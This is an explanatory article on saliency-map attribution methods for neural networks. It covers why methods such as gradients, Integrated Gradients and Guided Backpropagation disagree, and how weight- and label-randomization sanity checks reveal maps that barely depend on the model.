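# Saliency maps that ignore model parameters: when disagreement between attribution methods is an error

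## Saliency maps and two ways they can disagree

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each feature of an input (usually each pixel, if the input is a picture), meant to show how much that feature matters to a model's output. Engineers and researchers use these maps mostly on neural networks, whose millions of parameters nobody can interpret directly, to debug models, look for bias, or see which part of a chest X-ray a diagnosis was based on. An attribution method is a procedure that produces a saliency map from a model, an input and a chosen output. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often highlight different features for the same prediction by the same model.

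Saliency maps can disagree because the methods measure different things, each correctly, or because one of the maps is wrong. The maps alone rarely show which has happened, so it helps to begin with what each method computes.

### What the methods compute

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and assigns a numerical score, or logit, to each class on a fixed list. A last step turns these scores into probabilities. $S(x)$ denotes the score of the class under study. A neural network computes $S$ in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training sets the weights and biases. Networks for images rely on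 convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights slides across the whole picture. The outputs of one grid at all positions form a feature map.

The gradient of the class score is the list of its slopes,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

Entry $i$ is the rate at which $S$ changes when $x_i$ increases slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the layers. A colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, and the early image version of the method kept the largest absolute value (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). Gradient maps of image classifiers tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps of $N$ copies of the input, each with random noise $g_n$ added: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} E(x + g_n)$.

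Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature, $x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$, where $\odot$ means entry by entry. Integrated Gradients goes a step further. It starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$, an input that stands for the absence of the features (often all zeros, which is a black image), and averages the slope along the straight line from there to $x$:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = \Big(\int_0^1 \nabla S(x_\alpha)\, d\alpha\Big) \odot (x - \bar{x}), \qquad x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{x} + \alpha x.$$

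Here $\nabla S$ is the gradient, and the point $x_\alpha$ moves from the baseline to the input as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The attributions add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. Averaging the gradient along this path matters when the score has levelled off. Suppose $S$ depends on a single feature $x$, equals $x$ between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the input, even though the feature has raised the score from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, because the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the rest.

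Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, treats that average as the weight of the map, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The result is coarse. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies it by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

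DeconvNet (from "deconvolutional network") and Guided Backpropagation also send a signal backwards from the output, but they change what happens to it at each ReLU. The true gradient passes the signal on if the ReLU's input was positive on the way forward, and blocks it otherwise. DeconvNet disregards the forward input and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided Backpropagation applies both conditions. With made-up numbers for the four possible cases:

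| Forward input to the ReLU | Signal arriving from above | Gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided Backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the unit was active and pushed the class score down. The gradient is negative in this case, but the other two methods discard the negative value. Wang and colleagues consider this inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback of both methods.

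Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score as a quantity of "relevance" at the output and divides it among the units of each lower layer in turn. In the basic rule, unit $j$, with activation $a_j$ and weight $w_{jk}$ to unit $k$ above it, receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k,$$

which is a share of each $R_k$ in proportion to what $j$ put in. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The z+ rule (also LRP-α1β0) replaces every weight by its positive part, so that relevance flows back only along positive contributions. DeepLIFT, too, passes contributions down layer by layer, but it compares the network's activations with those for a reference input: in its Rescale rule, the slope of each nonlinear unit gives way to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input between reference and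 actual input.

In ReLU networks without biases, and with a reference of zero, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both reduce to gradient times input. Marco Ancona showed this, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the result in its analysis. The z+ rule is not equivalent to gradient times input under these conditions.

### One model, two correct rankings

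The smallest useful example is a model with two features and no ReLU, $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, at $x = (1, 5)$, where $f$ equals 8.

The gradient is $(3, 1)$ and ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input is $(3, 5)$ and ranks $x_2$ first. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises it by only 0.1. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5. The first map measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so they don't conflict over any fact about $f$. Someone deciding which feature to adjust needs the gradient, and someone asking how each feature contributed to the output of 8 needs gradient times input.

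Integrated Gradients also requires choosing a baseline $\bar{x}$. On any linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ the slope is $w$ everywhere, so the integral is $w$ and the map is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. (Adebayo and colleagues print half of this because their integral contains a stray factor of $\alpha$. Halved scores would no longer sum to the change in output.) From a baseline of $(0, 0)$ the map is $(3, 5)$, the same as gradient times input. From a baseline of $(0, 4)$ it is $(3, 1)$, so the ranking flips even though the method, model and input are unchanged. This map is also correct, because it divides up the difference between $f(1, 5) = 8$ and $f(0, 4) = 4$, and most of that difference is due to $x_1$.

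Completeness does not determine a unique map either. The pairs $(3, 5)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(8, 0)$ all sum to 8. Wang and colleagues point out that a method must set $d$ scores with only one prediction to constrain them, so designers have to add further requirements to get a particular answer, and different designers add different ones.

### How much the maps differ in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured disagreement most fully in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the results disagreed. The interviewees counted different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs as disagreement. They did not count different numbers, which 24 of the 25 regarded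 as not comparable across methods. The team recruited through explainable-machine-learning groups and mailing lists, so the 84% applies to people who use these tools daily and is weak evidence about anyone else.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. Four were the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, only need to query the model. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could enter. They used two tables (seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants and twenty features of 1,000 loan applicants), a corpus of news texts, and photographs.

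On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed, whichever model or metric was used. The two-feature example predicts this split. On a linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad both return $w$, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both return $w$ multiplied by the input. So a good part of the measured disagreement looks like the difference between sensitivity and contribution, which is predictable from the formulas.

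Other disagreements are harder to explain this way. For the neural network on the defendants' data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings on multiple defendants. For news texts, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position. On 1,449 photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation over pixels of 0.001, essentially none, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments of the picture, reached 0.90. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored region may matter, but the two comparisons also involve different methods, so we can't separate the two effects from these results.

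Practitioners have no settled way to handle such conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations chosen for their strong disagreement and asked which they would rely on. Common reasons for their choices were the method's theory or recency (33%) and a better match with their own intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, half used personal rules of thumb to resolve them and another 36% had no way to resolve them.

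### A map that ignores the model

One response to such disagreement is to stop asking which method is correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace each method to a few mathematical choices, such as the reference input, the path from it and the rule for passing relevance down. They write that when two methods differ, the question of which is correct "is usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which requirements one prefers. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue something similar about how stable a network's maps are. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's maps overlapped before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training. With LayerCAM, a pixel-by-pixel variant of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 had steadier maps than DenseNet201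 (an overlap of 0.777, against 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, another variant, the order reversed (0.643 against 0.690). Elangovan and Ting hold that both conclusions are valid within their own computational frameworks, and that it is a mistake to read either as a fact about the network alone.

This response is plainly right for the gradient and gradient times input. But it holds only if each map measures something about the model, a condition that those two methods meet and that is easy to overlook.

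Suppose a third procedure ignores the weights and returns a copy of the input, which is $(1, 5)$ in the example above. It ranks $x_2$ first, as gradient times input does, so someone who tried it only on $f$ could mistake it for another measure of contribution. If the first weight changes from 3 to 10, the gradient becomes $(10, 1)$ and gradient times input becomes $(10, 5)$, which ranks $x_1$ first, but the third map remains $(1, 5)$.

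The third map can be used to answer only questions whose answer is the same for every set of weights. If the right answer differs between the old model and the new one, a procedure that returns the same map for both must be wrong about at least one of them. "Which feature has the larger value?" has the same answer for every set of weights, but it is a question about the input. In a neural network, there could also be such questions about the architecture, the arrangement of layers that stays fixed while the weights vary. The map can't be used to answer any question about what the model has learned, so it isn't a different perspective on $f$, even though its ranking happened to match a correct one for the original weights.

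An edge detector, for example, marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. People also expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's outline, so they can mistake a drawing of edges for an explanation. A user who settles disagreements between methods by intuition, as many participants in the disagreement study did, has little protection against this mistake.

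No attribution method in serious use ignores the model as completely as a copy of the input does. Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z+ rule both multiply by the network's weights at every layer. Yet their maps barely change when experimenters replace many of those weights with random numbers or, in many cases, when they ask for an explanation of a different class. Researchers still dispute how much this shows, since a map could be insensitive to one change in a model and still be informative about something else. It is hard to say what evidence would show that a map is wrong, because its defenders can always reply that it answers a different question.

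## Experiments that randomize weights and labels

Nobody knows the correct importance scores for a large image classifier, so researchers can't check a saliency map against the truth, but they can run a weaker check of whether the map changes when the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues designed two such tests. In the weight randomization test, they compared the maps of a trained network with those of copies in which random numbers replaced learned weights. In the label randomization test, they compared the maps of a network trained on true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. Both tests follow the logic of randomization tests in statistics, which use an artificially randomized experiment as the control for the real one.

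### Randomizing the weights

The weight test starts with a trained network, an image and a saliency map for one class. The experimenter replaces some of the weights with random values, recomputes the map for the same image, and measures how similar the two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues drew the random values from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve with its tails cut off) and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

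"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of trained networks in two ways. Cascading randomization started with the layer that outputs the class scores and moved down toward the input, randomizing one more layer and recomputing the map at each step, until no learned weights were left. Independent randomization randomized each layer separately while all the other layers kept their trained weights.

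Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, using a widely distributed version whose top five guesses include the right class for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. They randomized it in 17 blocks, replacing the filter weights, the biases and the variables of batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's outputs. They also trained two small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. The first had two convolutional layers and a layer of 1,024 units, and it classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly. The second was a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions. It had layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units and classified 98.7% correctly.

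Cascading randomization is most informative at its first step, which randomizes only the top layer. This layer turns the network's features into class scores. The layers below still compute the same features, but the learned link between those features and "bird" or "dog" is gone. If a map stays the same at this step, it can't explain why the network favoured one class over another, though it could still mark the features that the lower layers respond to. Later steps show how many more layers, from the top down, can be randomized without changing the map. After the last step, any remaining similarity to the original map must come from the image, the architecture or the method's rule.

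Cascading randomization can't isolate the effect of a lower layer, because every layer above it is already random. Independent randomization can, but the trained layers above the random one then receive inputs unlike any in training, so the whole network's behaviour breaks down even though most of its weights are intact.

Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing it, so a map that only grew or shrank counted as unchanged. They then used four measures of similarity:

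- The signed rank correlation (Spearman's) compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders.
- The absolute rank correlation does the same after dropping the signs. For the maps $(3, -2, 1)$ and $(-3, 2, -1)$, the signed correlation is −1 and the absolute correlation is 1.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two maps, here five pixels wide, and averages the results.
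- The HOG measure (from "histogram of oriented gradients") divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly edges run in each direction within a cell, and correlates the two records.

For two windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the structural similarity is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

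where the small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the denominator away from zero. Identical windows score 1. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only on the ImageNet photographs, because the digits and clothes have a somewhat artificial structure.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find out what score indicates no similarity. For the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero, so a score of 0.5 is well above what noise produces. But because noise contains no picture, the comparison doesn't show how high two maps would score if they shared only the outline of the same bird. Later critics have disputed the use of SSIM partly for similar reasons. Adebayo and colleagues also set no threshold for passing the test, and only expected the maps of a trained and a random network to "differ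 substantially".

### Shuffling the labels

The label test compares a network trained on the true labels with one trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues permuted the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained the second network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. With no pattern to learn, this network could only memorize the training images one by one, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The team then computed maps for the same test images with both networks. They ran the test on the small networks, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

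Retraining a network on random labels tests whether a map depends on the relationship between images and labels. Randomizing the weights can't isolate this dependence because it destroys everything the network learned. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, if someone assigned random diagnoses to CT scans, retrained the network and got the same map as before, the map would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

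A map that does change is harder to interpret here than in the weight test, because two networks trained on the same true labels from different random starting weights also end up with different weights, and their maps may differ too. Comparing the maps of two such networks would be a useful control, since it would show how much of the change comes from the labels and how much from training a second network.

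### Results by method

Adebayo and colleagues published their results as curves and pictures, without a table of values. The pattern was as follows.

| Method | After weight randomization | After label randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes clearly | Changes substantially, as does SmoothGrad |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, but less than the gradient | Breaks up into disconnected patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The image stays visible, but the signed rank correlation falls to about zero | The signs change, but the image stays visible |
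| Guided Backpropagation | No change reported on any network or measure | Changes, but still marks most of a digit as positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change reported on any network or measure | Not discussed separately |

People often say that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass these tests while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. This is fair for the gradient, but Grad-CAM's pass is weaker. Adebayo and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as less sensitive, and on Inception v3 its SSIM curve was at the top of the plot with those of the two methods that failed. Guided Grad-CAM's failure adds little independent evidence, because the method takes all its fine detail from a Guided Backpropagation map.

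For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. In the maps from Inception v3, the bird's shape was still recognizable after several blocks had been randomized, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG were consistent with this. The signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at the maps would therefore have noticed little change, even though the division of pixels into those for and against the class no longer had any relation to the original.

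Both methods multiply a slope, or an average of slopes, by the input. To isolate the effect of that multiplication, Adebayo and colleagues took an image $x$ and two random vectors $u$ and $v$ as stand-ins for the gradients of two unrelated models, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. A simplified case shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels are black, with value 0, and the rest are white, with value 1, and suppose the entries of $u$ and $v$ are independent and as often positive as negative. Both products are zero at every black pixel. After dropping the signs, both maps therefore put all the black pixels at the bottom of the ranking, and the expected absolute rank correlation in a large image is

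$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

For $p = 0.8$ this gives 0.98, although the two "models" have nothing in common. The signed rank correlation has an expected value of 0, because the white pixels are equally likely to rank above or below the black ones. MNIST digits are close to this case because they are mostly black background. A photograph has fewer zeros, but its pixel values still scale both maps in the same way.

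This similarity isn't necessarily an error. With a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing to any model's score, because it is the same in the image and the baseline. Correct contribution maps for two unrelated models will therefore both show the digit on a blank background. But if the model's use of the digit's pixels changes, a correct map's scores for those pixels must change too, as they did for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. This defence doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation if its map keeps the same signs and ranking.

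Passing these tests doesn't show that a method is right. For the linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, a faulty procedure that returned the slopes in the wrong order, $(w_2, w_1)$, would respond to every change in the weights and so pass. Adebayo and colleagues therefore offer the tests as checks to run before using a method, and explicitly not as a verdict on existing methods. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, similarly regarded them as potentially useful first checks, not as the ultimate measure of quality.

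### The bug in the Guided Backpropagation code

The claim that Guided Backpropagation maps show no change at all is partly due to a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) repeated the cascading test on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and got different Guided Backpropagation maps from those in the original paper. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the implementation by Adebayo and colleagues, which made the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "remain identical for early layers". The maps should have changed when the randomization reached the layers near the input, but the faulty code kept them the same.

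The formula for Guided Backpropagation already makes perfect identity implausible. The last step of its backward pass is

$$\text{map} = W_1^\top s,$$

where $W_1$ holds the weights of the first layer and $s$ is the signal that reaches that layer from above, with its negative values set to zero. The map is thus a sum of first-layer filters, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. If the first layer has a single unit with weights $(3, 1)$, the map is always a multiple of $(3, 1)$. If random weights $(1, -2)$ replace them, the map becomes a multiple of $(1, -2)$, and no scaling can turn one into the other. A map from a network with a random first layer may still look like the photograph, for reasons that lie in the backward rule and the architecture, but its scores can't stay the same except by accident.

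Adebayo and colleagues issued a corrected version of their paper in November 2020. They still write that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "show no change regardless of degradation to the network", and in the abstract they describe some methods as independent of the model. This can't be literally true of the early layers. Elsewhere in that version, they write that the maps "remain almost unchanged" when a single layer is random, which is easier to defend if it refers to how the maps look.

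The corrected version also shows Guided Backpropagation maps for an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. According to the paper, the maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights are virtually indistinguishable. The bug affected the early layers, which are random in a completely random network. If the same code produced these maps, someone would need to repeat the comparison before it could count as evidence.

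The finding about the later layers holds up. Using existing software packages instead of the faulty code, Sixt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps for VGG-16 stay identical when the last layer is randomized. They conclude that a method that ignores the last layer can't faithfully explain the network's prediction. This is the more damaging half of the original claim for explaining a classification, because the last layer computes the class scores. The maps may still carry some information about the features in the early layers, which the original claim of complete independence ruled out. The corrected evidence therefore supports the claim that Guided Backpropagation barely depends on the later layers, but not the stronger claim that it ignores the model.

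### Removing the input from the product

One way to follow up on the split result for Integrated Gradients is to repeat the test without multiplying by the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this with an Inception network in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They compared the usual "global" form of Integrated Gradients with a "local" form that omits the factor $x - \bar{x}$ and keeps only the averaged slope. From the third step of the cascade on, the local maps looked random, while the global maps still showed the image. The SSIM of the local maps was almost half that of the global ones. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both forms from the first step on, as in the original study.

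Kokhlikyan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the other methods that don't alter the backward pass, including DeepLIFT, after removing the input factor. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the global maps again kept the shape of the digit, while the local maps looked random. This account doesn't explain the failures of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which the researchers attribute to a different cause.

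These results confirm that multiplying by the input makes the image visible in the map, but they don't show that the input factor is a defect. Without this factor, the maps measure sensitivity instead of contribution, so they change more visibly under randomization but no longer add up to the change in the output. Kokhlikyan and colleagues write that the global form fails the check on images, but it fails only when judged by appearance or SSIM. By signed rank correlation, both forms change as soon as one layer is randomized.

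The team also trained BERT, a language network, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then randomized it from the top layer down. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients gives each number a score, so the team added up the scores to get one per word. After randomization, the word scores had a median cosine similarity close to zero with the original ones, for both the global and the local form. (Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.) Kokhlikyan and colleagues say the input factor had so little effect because the numbers that represent a word have no visible structure comparable to the outline of an object, and because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum.

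From this they conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images. But their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. When they applied signed rank correlation to both, the values for images and the median for text were near zero, though the values for text were more spread out. Much of the apparent difference between images and text could therefore come from using different measures.

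Kokhlikyan and colleagues also warn that a random network's maps may be inaccurate. They measured infidelity, which scores how badly a map predicts the change in the output when the input changes. For the global form, the average over ten images was 2.8 in the trained Inception network and 12.7 million once the cascade had reached the middle of the network. They suggest that random weights make the function less smooth, so the gradients become noisy and the sum that approximates the integral becomes less exact. If so, part of the difference between maps before and after randomization is numerical error. The increase in infidelity is a poor guide to the size of that part, because infidelity also depends on the scale of the network's output. When only the final layer was randomized, infidelity fell from 2.8 to 0.06, which can hardly mean that the map had become more accurate.

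### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it, so a user can request a saliency map for the name or for any coordinate of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors: EfficientDet-D0, SSD and Faster R-CNN. They randomized the weights starting with the last layers and inspected maps for 15 randomly chosen pictures.

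They scored each combination by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random network's map still looked like an edge detector's output, whether its texture had changed, and whether it contained artefacts. Higher scores, up to a maximum of 7, meant a more sensitive method.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

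Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the success of an explanation depends more on the model than on the saliency method. The Guided Backpropagation scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they report that EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs. Without ReLUs, Guided Backpropagation is the same as the gradient, which was already known to pass, so its perfect score is to be expected.

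On Faster R-CNN, the random networks produced maps with a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image as the weights changed, but its texture stayed similar enough to keep SSIM high. The high score came from this artefact of the architecture, not from maps that kept showing the object.

The paper is also inconsistent about what passed the weight test. In the discussion of results, Padmanabhan and colleagues write that all the methods pass, since the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed. In the conclusion, they write that only EfficientDet-D0 passes and that the maps for SSD are insensitive to random weights. The same maps can support both statements because there is no agreed threshold for passing. They also counted a change in the range of scores before normalization as evidence of sensitivity, whereas Adebayo and colleagues, in the original test, removed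 such changes by scaling the maps first.

For the label test, the team trained two SSD detectors on sonar images of underwater debris, one with the true labels and the other with random labels and noise in the box positions. The team judged that every method passed, including Guided Backpropagation, although for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture. Adebayo and colleagues had also seen the Guided Backpropagation maps change under shuffled labels, but they judged it differently because the changed map still looked like a plausible explanation of the digit.

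### Similarity after full randomization in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports how similar saliency maps remain to the originals after the cascading test has randomized every learned weight. It covers several methods and networks, including ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. One of the methods is the LRP rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1, adapted to transformers. After full randomization, its maps still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps, the highest of all the methods tested on that network, and a HOG similarity of 0.469. The corresponding values for the ε-rule on VGG-16 were 0.341 and 0.457.

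These values are far from both 1 and the near-zero scores that Adebayo and colleagues got for noise. Some of the remaining similarity on VGG-16 probably comes from the input factor, since the ε-rule is closely related to gradient times input. The figures alone don't show how much of the similarity is this harmless effect and how much is real insensitivity to what the network learned.

The same study includes a comparison that doesn't use the maps. It describes the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths through the network, from the output down to the input, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and the randomized network:

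$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}.$$

Here $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of the path $\zeta$ in the two networks. $H$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. $H$ rose at the first randomized layer and soon levelled off near the value for fully random networks, even where the maps stayed similar. Across images, $H$ was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

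So the weights do affect the calculation behind these maps, but much of the effect disappears when the calculation is reduced to one score per pixel. The maps are still flawed, as *Playing the Network Backward* also concludes, because users see only the scores.

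## Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation can produce a recognizable copy of a photograph from a network whose weights are all random, because it sets negative signals to zero during the backward pass.

Researchers had noticed part of the problem before the randomization tests existed. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi asked whether DeconvNet and related methods are useful for visualizing individual units of a network, and called their answer "partially negative". They also combined DeconvNet with the gradient, as Guided Backpropagation does. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, the combination produced the crispest pictures, suppressing the background and preserving the edges. But according to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, some of these methods discriminated poorly between units, so a crisp picture revealed little about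 the unit it was meant to explain.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a simple random network the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

### Four filters and one patch

The network in the proof has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by an output layer. (Nie and colleagues call it a three-layer network because they count the ReLU.) The convolutional layer has $N$ filters, each a small grid of weights $w_i$, and applies every filter to every patch $y_j$ of the image. The output layer multiplies each result by a weight and adds everything up to get the score of class $k$:

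$$S_k = \sum_j \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{ij}^{k}\, \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j).$$

On the way back, each filter adds a copy of its own weights to the map, at the position of the patch, multiplied by the signal that arrives from above. In this network, the signal is just $V_{ij}^k$. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation leave out the filters that didn't respond to the patch, and Guided Backpropagation also leaves out those with a negative signal. Here is a made-up example with a patch of two pixels, $y = (3, 4)$, and four filters:

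| Filter | Response to the patch | Output weight | Gradient adds | Guided Backpropagation adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (−1, 2) | 5 | 1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | 7 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | none | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The gradient is correctly zero because, near this patch, the score is $(2y_1 - y_2) + (-y_1 + 2y_2) - (y_1 + y_2)$, which stays at zero however the two pixels change. Guided Backpropagation discards the filter that cancelled the other two, so both pixels get a positive attribution.

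Suppose a second class has the same output weights with their signs reversed. Of the three filters that respond, only $(1, 1)$ now has a positive signal, so the Guided Backpropagation map is again $(1, 1)$. The two maps are identical even though every filter that counted towards the first class counts against the second.

### The average over many filters

The numbers in the table make the cancellation exact. With many random filters it is only approximate, but the averages are easy to calculate. Nie and colleagues draw all the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $c^2$. Write $h(V)$ for the signal after each method's rule, so that $h(V) = V$ for the gradient and $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$ for Guided Backpropagation. Whether a filter responds depends on $w$ and $y$ but not on $V$, so the average of the sum splits into two factors:

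$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} h(V_i)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\, w_i\Big] = N \cdot \mathbb{E}[h(V)] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\, w\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The last factor is the average filter, with each filter that doesn't respond counted as zero. To calculate it, split $w$ into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch affects whether the filter responds. The part at right angles is as often positive as negative, whether the filter responds or not, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch counts only when it is positive, and its average is

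$$\int_0^\infty z\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,c}\, e^{-z^2/2c^2}\, dz = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399\,c.$$

The average filter is therefore $0.399\,c \cdot y/\|y\|$, where $\|y\|$ is the length of the patch as a vector. For $y = (3, 4)$, the length is 5 and the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $c = 1$, the average filter is $0.399 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, or about $(0.24, 0.32)$. No individual filter needs to look like the patch. The filters that respond point in many directions, but all of them point at least slightly towards the patch, and their average points in the same direction as the patch.

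This factor is the same for both methods, so the difference comes from $\mathbb{E}[h(V)]$. For the gradient it is $\mathbb{E}[V] = 0$, because a filter that responds to the patch is as likely to count against the class as for it. For Guided Backpropagation it is $\mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)]$, which is again $0.399\,c$. With 256 filters and $c = 1$, the Guided Backpropagation sum averages about $(24, 33)$, with a typical deviation of about 8 per entry. The gradient's sum averages $(0, 0)$, with a typical deviation of about 11. The gradient map of this network is therefore noise, though it is still the true gradient of a function with random slopes.

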